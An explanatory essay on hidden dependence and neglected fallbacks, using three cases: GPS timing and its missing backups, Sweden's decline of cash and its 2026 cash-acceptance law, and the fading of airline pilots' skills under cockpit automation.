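Most people know the Global Positioning System (GPS), a satellite network that the US military runs, as a way to find themselves on a map, but many organisations use it mainly as a clock. Phone networks, stock exchanges and power companies take the time from it. According to *Prioritizing PNT* (Brammer, 2026), a British government presentation on positioning, navigation and timing (PNT), the country's critical infrastructure would suffer more from losing timing than from losing positioning.

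### How a satellite gives the time

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts a coded signal that lets a receiver calculate when it was sent. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) changes that distance by about 300 metres, so the cheap quartz clock in a receiver is not nearly accurate enough for this.

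The receiver gets round the problem by treating its own clock error as one more unknown. Suppose it is at (x, y, z) and its clock is wrong by b seconds. Its measured distance to satellite i, whose position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) the satellite broadcasts, is then

ρᵢ = √[(xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²] + cb

where c is the speed of light. With four unknowns, the receiver needs signals from four satellites. Solving the four equations gives its position and also b, so it can correct its clock. If engineers have already surveyed the roof on which a receiver stands, only b is left to find, and one satellite will do. They prefer two, as a check, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011), a British study of what would happen if such signals failed. An ordinary receiver could then get the time to within a microsecond.

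A satellite transmits its signal with less than 100 watts, about the power of an old light bulb, from at least 20,000 kilometres away. The signal's power at the ground may be only a tenth of a millionth of a billionth of a watt, so almost any stronger transmitter nearby can block it. In 2002 one badly installed security camera in Douglas, on the Isle of Man, blocked GPS for a kilometre around. By 2011 anyone could buy a jammer, a device made to block the signal, for less than £20.

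### How the clock spread

Phone companies wanted exact time because a network can carry more traffic when its equipment starts each time slot at the same moment. Atomic clocks on the ground were accurate enough, but keeping many of them in step was difficult. GPS did this for free, and it let companies use cheap quartz clocks at each site. Financial firms needed precise times on their trades to establish which order came first and to leave a record for auditors. According to Brammer, electricity companies use satellite time to manage the flow of power and record sales.

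GPS began as a military system. In 1975 its first chief architect, Brad Parkinson, told Congress that civilians and businesses would be able to use it too. Dana Goward, a campaigner, tells this story in *GPS Backup at Home* (2026), published by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which presses governments to build backups. He describes how receivers shrank from racks of electronics with chairs for two operators to a microchip costing a few dollars. At that price, an engineer designing a phone mast had little reason to look for another source of time, and no reason to ask how many other industries had made the same choice.

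The older methods decayed through neglect. The Academy gives the everyday example of a driver who follows a satnav and has not bought a new road map for years. It also found that some organisations with more at stake had a backup but seldom practised using it, and that their staff did not always know how.

### Warnings in Washington

A US presidential commission concluded in the 1990s that GPS was open to interference. In May 1998 a presidential directive required the Department of Transportation to assess how vulnerable the country's transport had become. The department's Volpe Center wrote the report, which is dated 29 August 2001, according to *Radionavigation systems* (2004), a study for the department. Aviation Today reported that security concerns delayed publication for months. The department released the report on 10 September 2001.

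An earlier study by Johns Hopkins University had supported the idea that aircraft could navigate by GPS alone, but the Volpe team rejected it. They wanted backups for both position and timing wherever losing GPS could threaten lives or do major economic or environmental damage. The right mix of backups would depend on costs, benefits and how much risk people would accept. They also recommended that the government keep modernising Loran-C, a chain of powerful ground-based radio transmitters. Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) traces Loran back to the Second World War and reports that it covered 70% of the northern hemisphere at the height of the Cold War.

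Langhorne Bond, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), described what we would call drift. He said GPS had "crept into" communications, navigation and surveillance, so one failure could now bring down all of air traffic control. A manager at Raytheon complained that the report ignored the weaknesses of other systems, including Loran-C, whose own chains of transmitters could interfere with each other. Raytheon had a stake in the debate because it was developing a system to make GPS good enough for aircraft. The president of the International Loran Association, who called relying on GPS alone "almost criminal", also had a stake. A manager at Honeywell asked who would decide how much risk was acceptable, and how to keep the debate from dragging on for years.

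The department's agencies accepted Volpe's recommendations, and the department issued an action plan in 2002. It also set up a task force to work out which radio-navigation systems the country should pay for over the next ten years. But Loran-C needed users as well as money. Jim Carroll, who co-wrote the Volpe report, warned in 2001 that Loran-C's revival would be short if no branch of transport adopted it, and the cost of new equipment was already putting aviation users off. The US Coast Guard switched off its Loran-C transmitters in 2010. As with the passenger trains at Ithaca, the number of everyday users was no measure of Loran-C's value as a fallback.

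### An accidental system

The Royal Academy of Engineering learned of the closure while preparing its own study, and it grew more worried. It had found that GPS was a *shared dependency*, a single component that several seemingly independent services rely on, so that they can all fail together. False signals in a city, for instance, could cause road accidents while also confusing ambulances' navigation and knocking out their radios. An ambulance service might plan for crews to radio for directions if they lose navigation, but that plan would not work if the radios failed too.

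The Academy called this "an accidental system with a single point of failure". Nobody oversaw all the services that used the signal or how they affected one another, so nobody could reliably predict what a serious disruption would do. In the example of the twelve departments, the head office could at least have counted the departments that used the tool. But while a phone company may know that it uses GPS, its customers probably do not, and neither do the customers of those customers.

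Other satellite systems, such as Europe's Galileo, would help if GPS itself broke down. But they all broadcast in the same radio band, a violent solar storm could disturb them all, and most commercial jammers already blocked several at once.

The best-known number in the Academy's report came from the European Commission, which estimated that 6 to 7% of GDP in Western countries depended on satellite navigation. In the European Union that was €800 billion a year. The estimate gives an idea of how far the signal had spread through the economy, but it is a poor guide to what losing the signal would cost. A delivery firm without satnav, for example, would still deliver some parcels that day, though fewer than usual.

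The Academy's more useful finding was that backups were often "absent, inadequately exercised or inadequately maintained". An auditor can spot a missing backup from a list of equipment, but would have to switch off the main system to find out that staff no longer know how to use the backup.

### Ten minutes, two hours, five days, a month

For timing, the simplest fallback is a better clock. When the signal disappears, a receiver can keep time with its internal clock, which slowly drifts from the true time. How long the time stays usable depends on how much the buyer paid for the clock and how exact the time needs to be. The Academy compared the main types of clock.

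| Clock inside the receiver | Price in 2011 | How long it can manage without GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz, corrected for temperature | Pennies | Hardly at all |
| Quartz in a small heated oven | Tens to hundreds of pounds | Hours |
| Rubidium atomic clock | £1,000 or more | Days to months |

The Academy recommended that every service that depends on satellite signals, directly or indirectly, should say so in its service description and explain its plans for outages of different lengths, such as 10 minutes, 2 hours, 5 days and 1 month. It did not explain why it chose these durations, but they separate the clocks in the table fairly well. An oven-controlled clock would carry most sites through 10 minutes and probably 2 hours, but it would not last 5 days. If a regulator asked only whether a site had a backup, the owners of an oven-controlled clock and a rubidium clock could both truthfully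 answer yes.

Stating these plans openly would also help with the shared dependency. Suppose a hospital's plan for a five-day outage relies on mobile phones, but the phone company has planned for only two hours. Each plan may look sensible to the people who wrote it, and only someone who reads both will notice that the hospital's plan fails after two hours.

The Academy also wanted critical services to put satellite failure in their risk registers, the lists of dangers that managers are supposed to review regularly. It asked the British government to consider jamming trials, in which the authorities would warn everybody and block the signal for a few hours to see what stopped working.

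In earlier, smaller trials at sea, the lighthouse authority Trinity House and a government defence laboratory jammed GPS and found that receivers often gave a false position instead of reporting a fault. Planners working only on paper would probably have missed this. Some errors were absurd, showing ships many miles inland and moving at close to the speed of sound. Others were only tens or hundreds of metres, and a crew in fog might well have believed them.

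A national trial would carry some of the danger it was meant to measure. The Academy pointed out that when many linked systems raise alarms at once, operators can lose track of what is happening. That is a reason to keep a trial short and announce it well ahead, though advance warning also makes the test easier to pass.

### Thirteen microseconds in January 2016

Five years later, a GPS error tested some of this. GPS time has run without a break since January 1980, while UTC, the world's legal time, occasionally gains a leap second. The satellites therefore broadcast a small correction that lets receivers convert between the two. At 23:26 on 25 January 2016, one satellite began to broadcast a wrong correction.

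Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues found in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly of 25-26 January* that 15 satellites had sent out the bad data by the time operators repaired the last of them at 13:11 the next day. Clocks that used it were wrong by about 13 microseconds, more than 300 times the 40 nanoseconds that the US government gives as the conversion's normal maximum error. Navigation was unaffected, because receivers work out their position in GPS's own time.

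The trouble began when the US Air Force removed the oldest satellite from service as part of routine maintenance. This set off a fault in the ground software, according to a statement that Chronos Technology (2016) reproduced. Users raised the alarm, and the Air Force confirmed the problem a little over eight hours after the first bad message.

*The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the anomaly affected many thousands of clocks. *GPS Error Caused ’12 hours of problems’ for Companies* (Baraniuk, 2016) reports that several telecoms clients of Chronos, a company that monitors timing signals, faced 12 hours of system errors, and that BBC radio broadcasts were disrupted. Kovach and colleagues judged that the large majority of GPS users felt no effect, while a "small but very high-value community" saw it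 clearly. Phone companies and a broadcaster had trouble on the same night for the same reason, as the Academy had predicted, but on a scale small enough that few people outside those industries noticed.

Receivers could also have avoided the problem. The bad correction carried a reference date in May 2014, when it should have carried one about three days in the future. A receiver that followed the published specification would have rejected it, and a significant number did. Every user on Earth could also receive at least one correct version throughout the incident. Whether a company was affected therefore depended largely on how the maker of its receiver had written the software, which the company had probably never checked.

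A plan for losing the signal would not have helped much, because the signal never went away. A rubidium clock can take over when a receiver detects that GPS is lost, but it doesn't help if the receiver keeps using GPS. An independent source of time would have exposed the error. Chronos was also receiving eLoran, the modern version of Loran, and found that eLoran's timing was unaffected.

### Where the backups stand in late 2026

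The United States still has no national backup for civilian users. The search for one was still on the agenda at a House of Representatives hearing on 4 June, according to Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates much of the radio spectrum, opened an inquiry into commercial alternatives in early 2025. It had still not proposed a rule by September 2026, when an industry group asked it to move faster, according to Jacobson's *Wireless Infrastructure Association Signals Support of GPS Alternatives* (2026).

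A backup is difficult partly because it needs radio frequencies that other people already use. Dozens of groups oppose a plan by NextNav, a company that wants spectrum for a ground-based system, and they fear that the FCC will adopt parts of it, according to Neenan's *Dozens of Groups Urge Top Trump Officials to Oppose NextNav Plan* (2026). The Pentagon is developing alternatives for its own forces. In October, government auditors told it to see whether the separate military programmes could be merged, according to RNTF's *GAO Dings DOD on PNT Leadership... Again* (2026). Goward wants the Pentagon to build a system that civilians can use as well.

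Britain has a plan and a budget for replacing satellite signals if they fail, but no working replacement yet. Brammer reports an assessment that 97% of the country's critical infrastructure depended on satellite navigation, and says Britain had nothing it could deploy if the signals were lost. Planners now assume they may have to manage without them for at least 30 days. The government's Space Strategy, excerpted in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), puts £248 million into a National Timing Centre, to supply time from the ground, and £71 million into eLoran. An official notice on Find a Tender (2025) gave April 2027 as the estimated start of the eLoran contract, and the science minister, Vallance (2025), promised the service by 2030 in *Lord Vallance speech at Royal Institute of Navigation*. He also promised a network to detect interference by 2029. In 2011,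 the Academy had asked the government to look into such a network.

Some British measures cost much less. Brammer's presentation lists a wargame for April 2026 on how losing the signals would affect critical infrastructure. In October the government advised mariners to practise with alternatives to GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). It also began asking who uses Britain's older radio time signal, as RNTF's *UK is asking users about 60kHz time signal* (2026) reported. The answers will be most useful if some come from people who keep a receiver only for emergencies.

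South Korea is ahead of both. It has three eLoran transmitters, and on 1 December its oceans ministry announced plans for three more on the eastern and southern coasts, but with no sites, schedule or budget, according to the news story reposted in RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026). To find its position with eLoran, a ship needs a receiver on board and signals from at least three transmitters at once, so a breakdown at any of the present three could leave it unable to get a position from the system.

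South Korea probably moved first because it loses GPS so often. One of its politicians counted 248 days of North Korean jamming in 2025, up from 78 the year before, and the disruption had affected 78 ships in 2026 by the time of the announcement. In a country where GPS almost never fails, a second system can look like a waste of money for decades.

### Whether anyone decided to depend

*Global reliance on GPS creates new risks*, a briefing from the consultancy Oxford Analytica, describes this dependence as both unplanned and unanticipated. "Unanticipated" is hard to defend after 2001, and "unplanned" is easier to defend, although officials made several large decisions as the dependence grew.

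The decision to open the signal to civilians let people use GPS without requiring them to give up anything else. In aviation, officials came much closer to choosing dependence. The FAA paid for the Johns Hopkins study that endorsed GPS as the sole means of navigation, and it planned to start removing ground beacons in 2008. By the end of 2001, with the Volpe report under review, it was delaying that timetable. The FAA had considered whether to rely on GPS alone early enough to reconsider before the removals were due to begin.

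The closure of Loran-C is the strongest evidence against the claim that nobody decided to depend on GPS. Congress let the Coast Guard switch it off only if the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the country did not need it as a backup for GPS, and the Secretary did so. But the certification settled only whether the government needed that particular system. It left open what phone companies, banks and power grids would use as a backup instead. Most of them already took their time from GPS, and keeping the transmitters on would have helped them only if they had also bought Loran receivers, which nobody required them to do.

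The claim that dependence can build up without anyone deciding on it is strongest for satellite timing. Thousands of firms each bought a sensible piece of equipment, and no public body was responsible for their combined dependence. Britain has since made one department responsible for the whole risk, and that department could now decide whether to accept it.

### What a backup is worth

None of these critics wants to give up GPS, so the choice is whether to have a fallback for it. Goward, who has spent years warning about its weaknesses, calls it the most economically beneficial technology since radio, and Brammer's guidelines keep satellites at the centre of British plans. GPS is free to receive, has made phone networks cheaper to run, and helps ambulances find people.

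The Space Strategy estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost Britain £1.4 billion for a day and £7.64 billion for a week. The Academy thought that a solar storm bad enough to disrupt the signals for many days had about a 1% chance in any year. If such a storm caused a week's losses, the expected loss would be roughly £76 million a year. The timing centre and eLoran together cost £319 million. They would pay for themselves in just over four years if they prevented all of that loss, and in about 17 years if they prevented a quarter of it.

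This calculation leaves out the cost of running the backups, and a great solar storm would do other damage that backup clocks could not prevent. It also leaves out jamming, sabotage and ordinary faults. Including them would strengthen the case for backups, but nobody has a reliable figure for how likely a hostile country is to attack the signals. If solar storms were the only risk, the backups would look like reasonable insurance but not much of a bargain.

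The weekly estimate may also be too low. It averages about £1.1 billion a day, less than the cost of the first day, so it seems to assume that people would adapt as the week went on. Some would, but many sites have clocks that keep good time for hours or days after the signal is lost. As those clocks drifted one after another, services that had survived the first day could begin to fail on the third or fifth.

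## Sweden's move away from cash: a drift that was measured and partly checked

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, measured the move away from cash as it happened, whereas warnings about satellite timing came in occasional reports, years apart. In the Riksbank's first survey of payment habits, in 2010, 39% of people had made their latest payment in cash. In 2025, 5% had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop.

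No law abolished cash, and the Riksbank still issues notes and coins. Shoppers found cards easier, some shops stopped taking cash, and banks cut their cash services while building an app that competed with cash. None of them had to decide whether the country should keep cash as a fallback. Parliament has since decided part of that question with a law that has required food shops and pharmacies to accept cash since July 2026.

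### What the survey asks

The survey question is "How did you pay for your last purchase in a shop?", according to the Riksbank's *Surveys on payment habits of individuals and businesses in Sweden*. That wording dates from 2018. Before then, the question covered the latest payment of any kind, according to a footnote in the Riksbank's *Payment patterns in Sweden 2018* (2018). The table combines figures from that publication with later ones from the bank's *Payments in Sweden 2020* (2020), *Payments Report 2024* (2024) and *Payments Report 2026* (2026).

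| Year | Paid in cash | What the question covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 39% | Latest payment |
| 2012 | 33% | Latest payment |
| 2014 | 23% | Latest payment |
| 2016 | 15% | Latest payment |
| 2018 | 13% | Latest purchase in a shop |
| 2020 | 9% | Latest purchase in a shop |
| 2022 | 8% | Latest purchase in a shop |
| 2023 | 10% | Latest purchase in a shop |
| 2025 | 5% | Latest purchase in a shop |

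The new wording makes the 2016 and 2018 results hard to compare, because leaving out online payments should have raised the cash share and leaving out money handed to friends should have lowered it. The rise in 2023 is also doubtful. The Riksbank had other data suggesting that cash use was still falling, and thought people might have been spending notes they had withdrawn when Russia invaded Ukraine. With about 2,000 respondents, a result near 10% can also be off by more than a percentage point by chance. These problems are small compared with the fall from about two people in five to one in twenty.

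The figure is a share of people, not of the money they spent, so a small cash purchase counts as much as a large card purchase. The survey leaves out anyone over 84. It also measures how people pay, not whether they could pay if cards failed. About eight in ten people in the 2025 survey had cash at home, but nearly all of them had paid for their latest purchase some other way.

### How each choice encouraged the next

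Cards replaced most of the cash in shops. In 2025 people used a card, or a card stored in a phone, for about 92% of their latest shop purchases. Outside shops, many people turned to Swish, an app from the Swedish banks that moves money between accounts within seconds. About 10% of people had used it in the previous month in 2014, about 60% in 2018 and 91% in 2025. Hardly anyone uses Swish at a shop till, but it probably removed a common reason to carry notes, paying back a friend. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025) lists Swish's early launch among the causes of the decline in cash. The pandemic further increased digital payment, especially among the elderly, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2022* (2022).

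Cash is useful only if customers carry it and shops accept it, so each side's choices affect the other's. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers a month and pays 3,000 kronor a month to count and collect cash, regardless of how much it takes. If 40% of customers pay in cash, each cash payment costs the shop 0.75 kronor. At 5%, the cost rises to 6 kronor, which gives the shop a good reason to stop accepting cash. Its customers then have less reason to carry cash, so they use cards at other shops too, which raises the cost of each cash payment there.

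By 2019, falling use was making it expensive for banks and transport firms to supply cash to the whole country, according to the Riksbank's *Payments in Sweden 2019* (2019). When a bank stops taking deposits of notes and coins, local shopkeepers must carry their takings further. In the Riksbank's 2025 survey of 898 small businesses, a third did not accept cash, and about half of those had stopped within the past five years. Their main reason was the risk of crime, followed by the time that cash takes to handle and the difficulty of depositing it. A shopkeeper who fears robbery may therefore stop taking cash even if many customers still want to use it.

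This feedback cannot explain most of the early decline. In April 2019, 98% of shops selling everyday goods still took cash, as did 82% of those selling durable goods such as furniture. The share of people paying in cash had already fallen by two thirds, so shoppers were giving up cash while most shops still accepted it. Refusals probably matter more now, because they make it harder for people to return to cash. About one in three people who have wanted to pay cash in a shop have been refused.

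Shops have also been slower to give up cash than many expected. Just under a decade ago, two thirds of Swedish merchants said they would stop accepting it by 2030, according to a study by the KTH technical university cited in Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026). In 2025, two thirds of small businesses still took it. The surveys covered different firms, and 2030 is some years away, but the feedback has not yet led most shops to stop taking cash.

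### The first response: a duty on banks

Officials saw the problem well before they required any shop to accept cash. Where companies had stopped offering cash services, the state paid local agents to provide them. County authorities supported 20 such agents in 2014 and 38 by 2019. Under its former governor Stefan Ingves, the Riksbank asked for banks to be legally required to provide cash services, because banks had cut these services too fast, according to FF News' *ATMIA welcomes Swedish Central Bank support for access to cash*. In November 2019 the Riksbank said something must be done to slow the decline.

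Parliament did place a duty on the larger banks, and the regulator's detailed rules date from 2020, when the survey figure was 9%. Under the duty, which is still in force, the banks may leave at most 0.3% of the population, about 30,000 people, more than 25 kilometres from a place to withdraw cash. For places where businesses can deposit their takings, the limit is 1.22%.

In the summer of 2025, the banks met the first of these targets even though many cash machines were out of order. Bankomat, which the banks own, had started filling its own machines instead of using Loomis, for several years the only firm moving cash in Sweden. Between May and September, up to 30% of Bankomat's cash and deposit machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few working cash machines. The regulator still found that 99.7% of people lived within 25 kilometres of somewhere to withdraw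 money.

The figure held up largely because ICA supermarkets count as withdrawal points, according to the county authority that monitors payment services. In December 2025 they made up about 41% of the total. But only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only if staff think there is enough cash in the till. The banks missed the target for business deposits in July, but the financial regulator dropped the case because it found no national shortage on the day it received the file or the day after the incident.

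Distance is also a poor measure of capacity. Banks could remove 838 cash machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still obey the rule, but the few left could hardly serve everyone during a long card system failure. The targets are national, so the places without service can cluster, and four northern counties contain 80% of the people whom the 0.3% exemption leaves too far from a withdrawal point. Still, those counties have lost fewer cash services than the rest of the country since the rule began, and some have gained them. The rule has therefore protected access where services were scarcest, though it did not guarantee that the machines worked.

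### The duty to accept cash

The government's bill of 12 March 2026, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), followed a finance ministry inquiry in 2024 and proposed requiring shops to accept cash. Parliament approved it in May, and the law took effect on 1 July. *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026) requires food shops and pharmacies to take cash wherever they have a staffed till. They must accept payments of up to a tenth of an official index amount, about 5,900 kronor this year, with no more than 25 coins.

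A shop is exempt if it cannot keep the premises safe, or if the cost of handling cash would force it to close. It may also refuse a particular sale for an acceptable reason. Nobody supervises compliance with the law, and a shop that ignores it pays no fine. In the Social Democrat motion *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:199 Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt*, Damberg asked the government to propose some form of supervision. Coop, which has about 800 shops, told reporters that one of them, which had been robbed repeatedly, would stay cash-free.

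On the same day, banks became required to provide places for private customers to deposit cash, and services for businesses that need change or want to deposit their takings, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*. These duties may do more to weaken the feedback than the rule for shops, since they address one of the reasons businesses gave for refusing cash. The law doesn't cover health centres or public authorities, although parliament has asked the government to look into including some public services. Parliament also left out staffed petrol stations, which the Riksbank had wanted to include.

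*Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen*, from the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, says the law is no real comeback for cash. That seems right, because nearly all food shops already took cash, and the law mainly stops them from refusing it later. It came more than six years after the Riksbank called for slowing the decline of cash, when only one person in twenty was still paying in cash.

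It is hard to say how much the surveys contributed. They gave officials a public record of the decline that nobody could easily dispute, and the Riksbank used them in its warnings. But fear of war may have influenced people more. In the spring of 2022, 36% of Swedes thought the decline in cash was bad. Almost half thought so in 2023 and again in 2025, and the Riksbank suggests that Russia's invasion of Ukraine helped to change their minds. The government wanted a means of payment that would work during a crisis or cyberattack and for people who cannot pay digitally.

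It is also too early to see the law's effects. The Riksbank normally surveys people every two years, so the next result is due in 2027. Rules the bank adopted in 2025 also require payment companies to report card payments and cash withdrawals to it, and reporting is planned to start on 1 October 2026. Those reports should show changes sooner and without relying on people's memories.

### Cash at home and cards without a connection

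The Riksbank advises households to keep around 1,000 kronor (roughly $100) in cash per adult, in mixed notes and coins. It also wants people to spend cash regularly, so that shops and transport firms stay in practice at handling it. All of this is only advice, as is its proposal that parliament set a limit of 10,000 kronor on cash purchases in shops, which would make money laundering harder without affecting everyday purchases.

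For most people, a card that works without a connection may be a more useful fallback than cash. In 2025 there were few ways to pay offline, and contactless and phone payments did not work offline at all, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*. That October, banks, card networks and retailers agreed with the Riksbank to expand the options by 1 July 2026, a target set out in the Riksbank's *Offline card payments should be possible no later than 1 July 2026* (2025). They met the target, and the Riksbank announced the new arrangements that day in *Offline card payments* (2026). The arrangements rest on a voluntary agreement, which many of the participating companies had no legal obligation to join.

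Normally a shop's card terminal sends each purchase to the customer's bank for approval. When the connection fails, the customer puts the card in the terminal and enters the PIN, and the chip approves the purchase itself, up to a set amount. The terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns, and the shop is paid only after that. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* describes a system meant to work through interruptions of up to seven days. It covers purchases of food, medicine, fuel and other essentials by most adults with a card from one of the seven banks in the agreement.

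Offline payment still excludes phones, and more people are paying with them. In 2025, 18% of people made their latest shop purchase with a card stored in a phone, twice the share in 2023. Some of them will have left the physical card at home or forgotten the PIN. Swish does not work offline either, though the Riksbank and the banks are studying whether it could. Many small businesses name Swish as their backup for when the internet fails. They may be able to use a mobile connection, but if that fails too, they lose both their usual way of taking payment and their backup. A terminal also needs electricity, so cash remains useful even for customers with the right card.

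### Who lost out in the meantime

People without a bank account had the most to lose. In January 2026 they could pay a bill in only 32 places in Sweden, and county authorities had been warning about this since 2022. The Riksbank had also seen signs that banks were refusing accounts more often, partly because of rules against money laundering. Appeals against a refusal often take about six months. According to the financial regulator, the four largest banks had improved by October 2025 but needed to improve further.

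Traders who still took cash also had trouble depositing it. Many deposit machines accept no coins and only 500 to 1,000 kronor a day, which a busy shop could take in an hour. These machines still count towards the banks' legal target.

These are real burdens, but nobody has a good figure for the total harm. The surveys record how often shops turned cash away, but not whether the customer then paid by card, walked to another shop or went home without medicine.

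### Whether the trend needed correcting

The Riksbank says that paying has become faster and easier for the vast majority of Swedes. In 2018, half of those surveyed welcomed the decline in cash, while 27% disliked it. Seven in ten said they could manage without cash, both that year and in 2025. Supporters of the change can argue that people without bank accounts need accounts, and that it makes little sense to have every food shop handle cash for their sake. Ulrika Dahlin of the grocery trade association warns that a few kinds of business may now have to bear the cost of cash for the whole country.

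But people who can manage without cash day to day may still want it available in an emergency. Those who told the Riksbank in 2025 that they needed cash were mostly thinking of technical failures, crises or war. Almost half of all respondents disliked the decline in cash, although hardly any had used it for their latest purchase. Disliking the decline doesn't show that people would pay to keep cash, though, and Kahn's test for the Ithaca trains was how much people would pledge to keep them. The closest Swedish evidence is from 2018, when the Riksbank asked what people would do if each withdrawal cost 3 to 5 kronor. About 30% said they would keep using cash as often as before, and about 30% said they would switch to cards.

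So there was little reason to push people back to cash for everyday shopping. The case for requiring food shops and pharmacies to accept cash is much stronger, because people can't put off buying food or medicine for long, and most of these shops already had the tills, change and trained staff.

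## Pilots and endoscopists: skills that fade when a machine does the work

Sometimes the fallback is a person's skill, which is harder to check than equipment such as a shop's cash till. A pilot who last navigated without a computer ten years ago looks the same as one who did it last week, and may be just as confident.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's or organisation's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. People keep many skills by using them, and a machine that does the task takes away that practice. While the machine works, nobody notices the loss, because nobody sees what the person could do alone. People discover it when the machine fails or someone switches it off, and they need the skill again.

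A refresher course may be enough for someone who has forgotten a skill, but someone who never learned it needs the whole training. An organisation can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, if its experienced staff retire and their successors have always worked with the machine on.

### Sixteen pilots and a simulator

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their progress and picturing where the aircraft was.

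Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether airline pilots show the same split when they fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots had spent 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's progress along it and sets up each new leg. Each pilot flew a simulator for about five hours, with a copilot who carried out orders but offered no help.

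To test hand-eye skills, the team had the pilots fly with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that told them how to steer, and then by hand without that display. Pilots missed an assigned speed if they strayed more than 10 knots from it, and an assigned altitude if they strayed more than 300 feet. Only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised without any of these aids, yet they mostly flew well. While arriving at the airport without the aids, they missed 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes, compared with 4 speeds and 1 altitude on autopilot. These differences were not statistically significant, though a study of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate one. The pilots had more trouble during the busy few minutes when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 14 of 64 speeds.

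The team then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune in a beacon, and fifteen could fly to it. They made their mistakes afterwards, when keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Four pilots read a descent from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to start it. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles. Three went below the lowest permitted altitude, and six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

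The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments, and then made some instruments fail. The pilots almost always noticed a problem, but often did not deal with it properly. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters in the cockpit were working. When every airspeed reading went wrong, 15 set off the stall warning, which means the wings were close to losing lift, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

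Casner told Inside Science that the split arises because hand-eye skills are like riding a bicycle and tend to stay once learned well, while cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation.

The experiment doesn't show that any skill had faded. The team tested each pilot in one day, so nobody knows how well the same people had navigated by beacon earlier in their careers, and there was no comparison group of pilots who had never used the computer. The fading is an inference from the pilots' training and from the 1971 experiment. That inference is reasonable for navigation but weaker for faulty instruments, because three of the 16 pilots did not report thorough training in handling them, and pilots who still practised such failures did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

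About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but this could be because weaker navigators were more inclined to daydream. Automation was supposed to give pilots more time to follow the flight, and Casner and colleagues think pilots who use the time that way may keep their skills.

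These results are now twelve years old, and not all research supports the idea that pilots keep their hand-flying skills without practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) gave 57 Airbus pilots a 45-minute simulated approach and landing, and found that practice and training made a significant difference. Their pilots varied widely in how much they had practiced, which would make the effect of practice easier to detect than among 16 veterans.

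More recent evidence comes mainly from accidents. *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022), from the US aviation regulator, reports a pattern of hand-flying errors in unusual events and links it to weak cognitive skills, which fits the simulator results. Outside the airlines, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a warning issued last month by a general aviation safety committee. The committee said that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes in which pilots fly aircraft under their control into the ground. Neither source measures how much pilots' skills have declined.

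### Advice about flights, rules about simulators

The FAA had raised the problem before Casner and colleagues published. In January 2013, its safety alert *Manual Flight Operations* reported that an analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA credited autopilots with making flying safer, but was concerned that pilots who used them continuously might become slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low.

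A second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), went further, advising airlines to encourage pilots to sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights. The 2022 document repeats this advice and says that pilots on average hand-fly only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing. It also states that it is not legally binding.

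The binding rule concerns simulators. The FAA adopted it in November 2013 but did not require airlines to comply until March 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The current text is in eCFR's *Pilots*, part of the online code of US federal regulations. Within the previous 24 months, an airline pilot must have practised several manoeuvres by hand:

- flying slowly
- flying without reliable airspeed readings
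- departing and arriving on instruments
- recovering from an upset, such as an extreme bank
- recovering from a full stall

Pilots must also practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. Unreliable airspeed led 15 of Casner's 16 pilots to the edge of a stall, so the rule covers a real weakness. Two years is a long interval for cognitive skills, which had deteriorated after four months in the 1971 experiment. But airline pilots fly between these sessions and must also practise other manoeuvres by hand, such as taking off with a failed engine.

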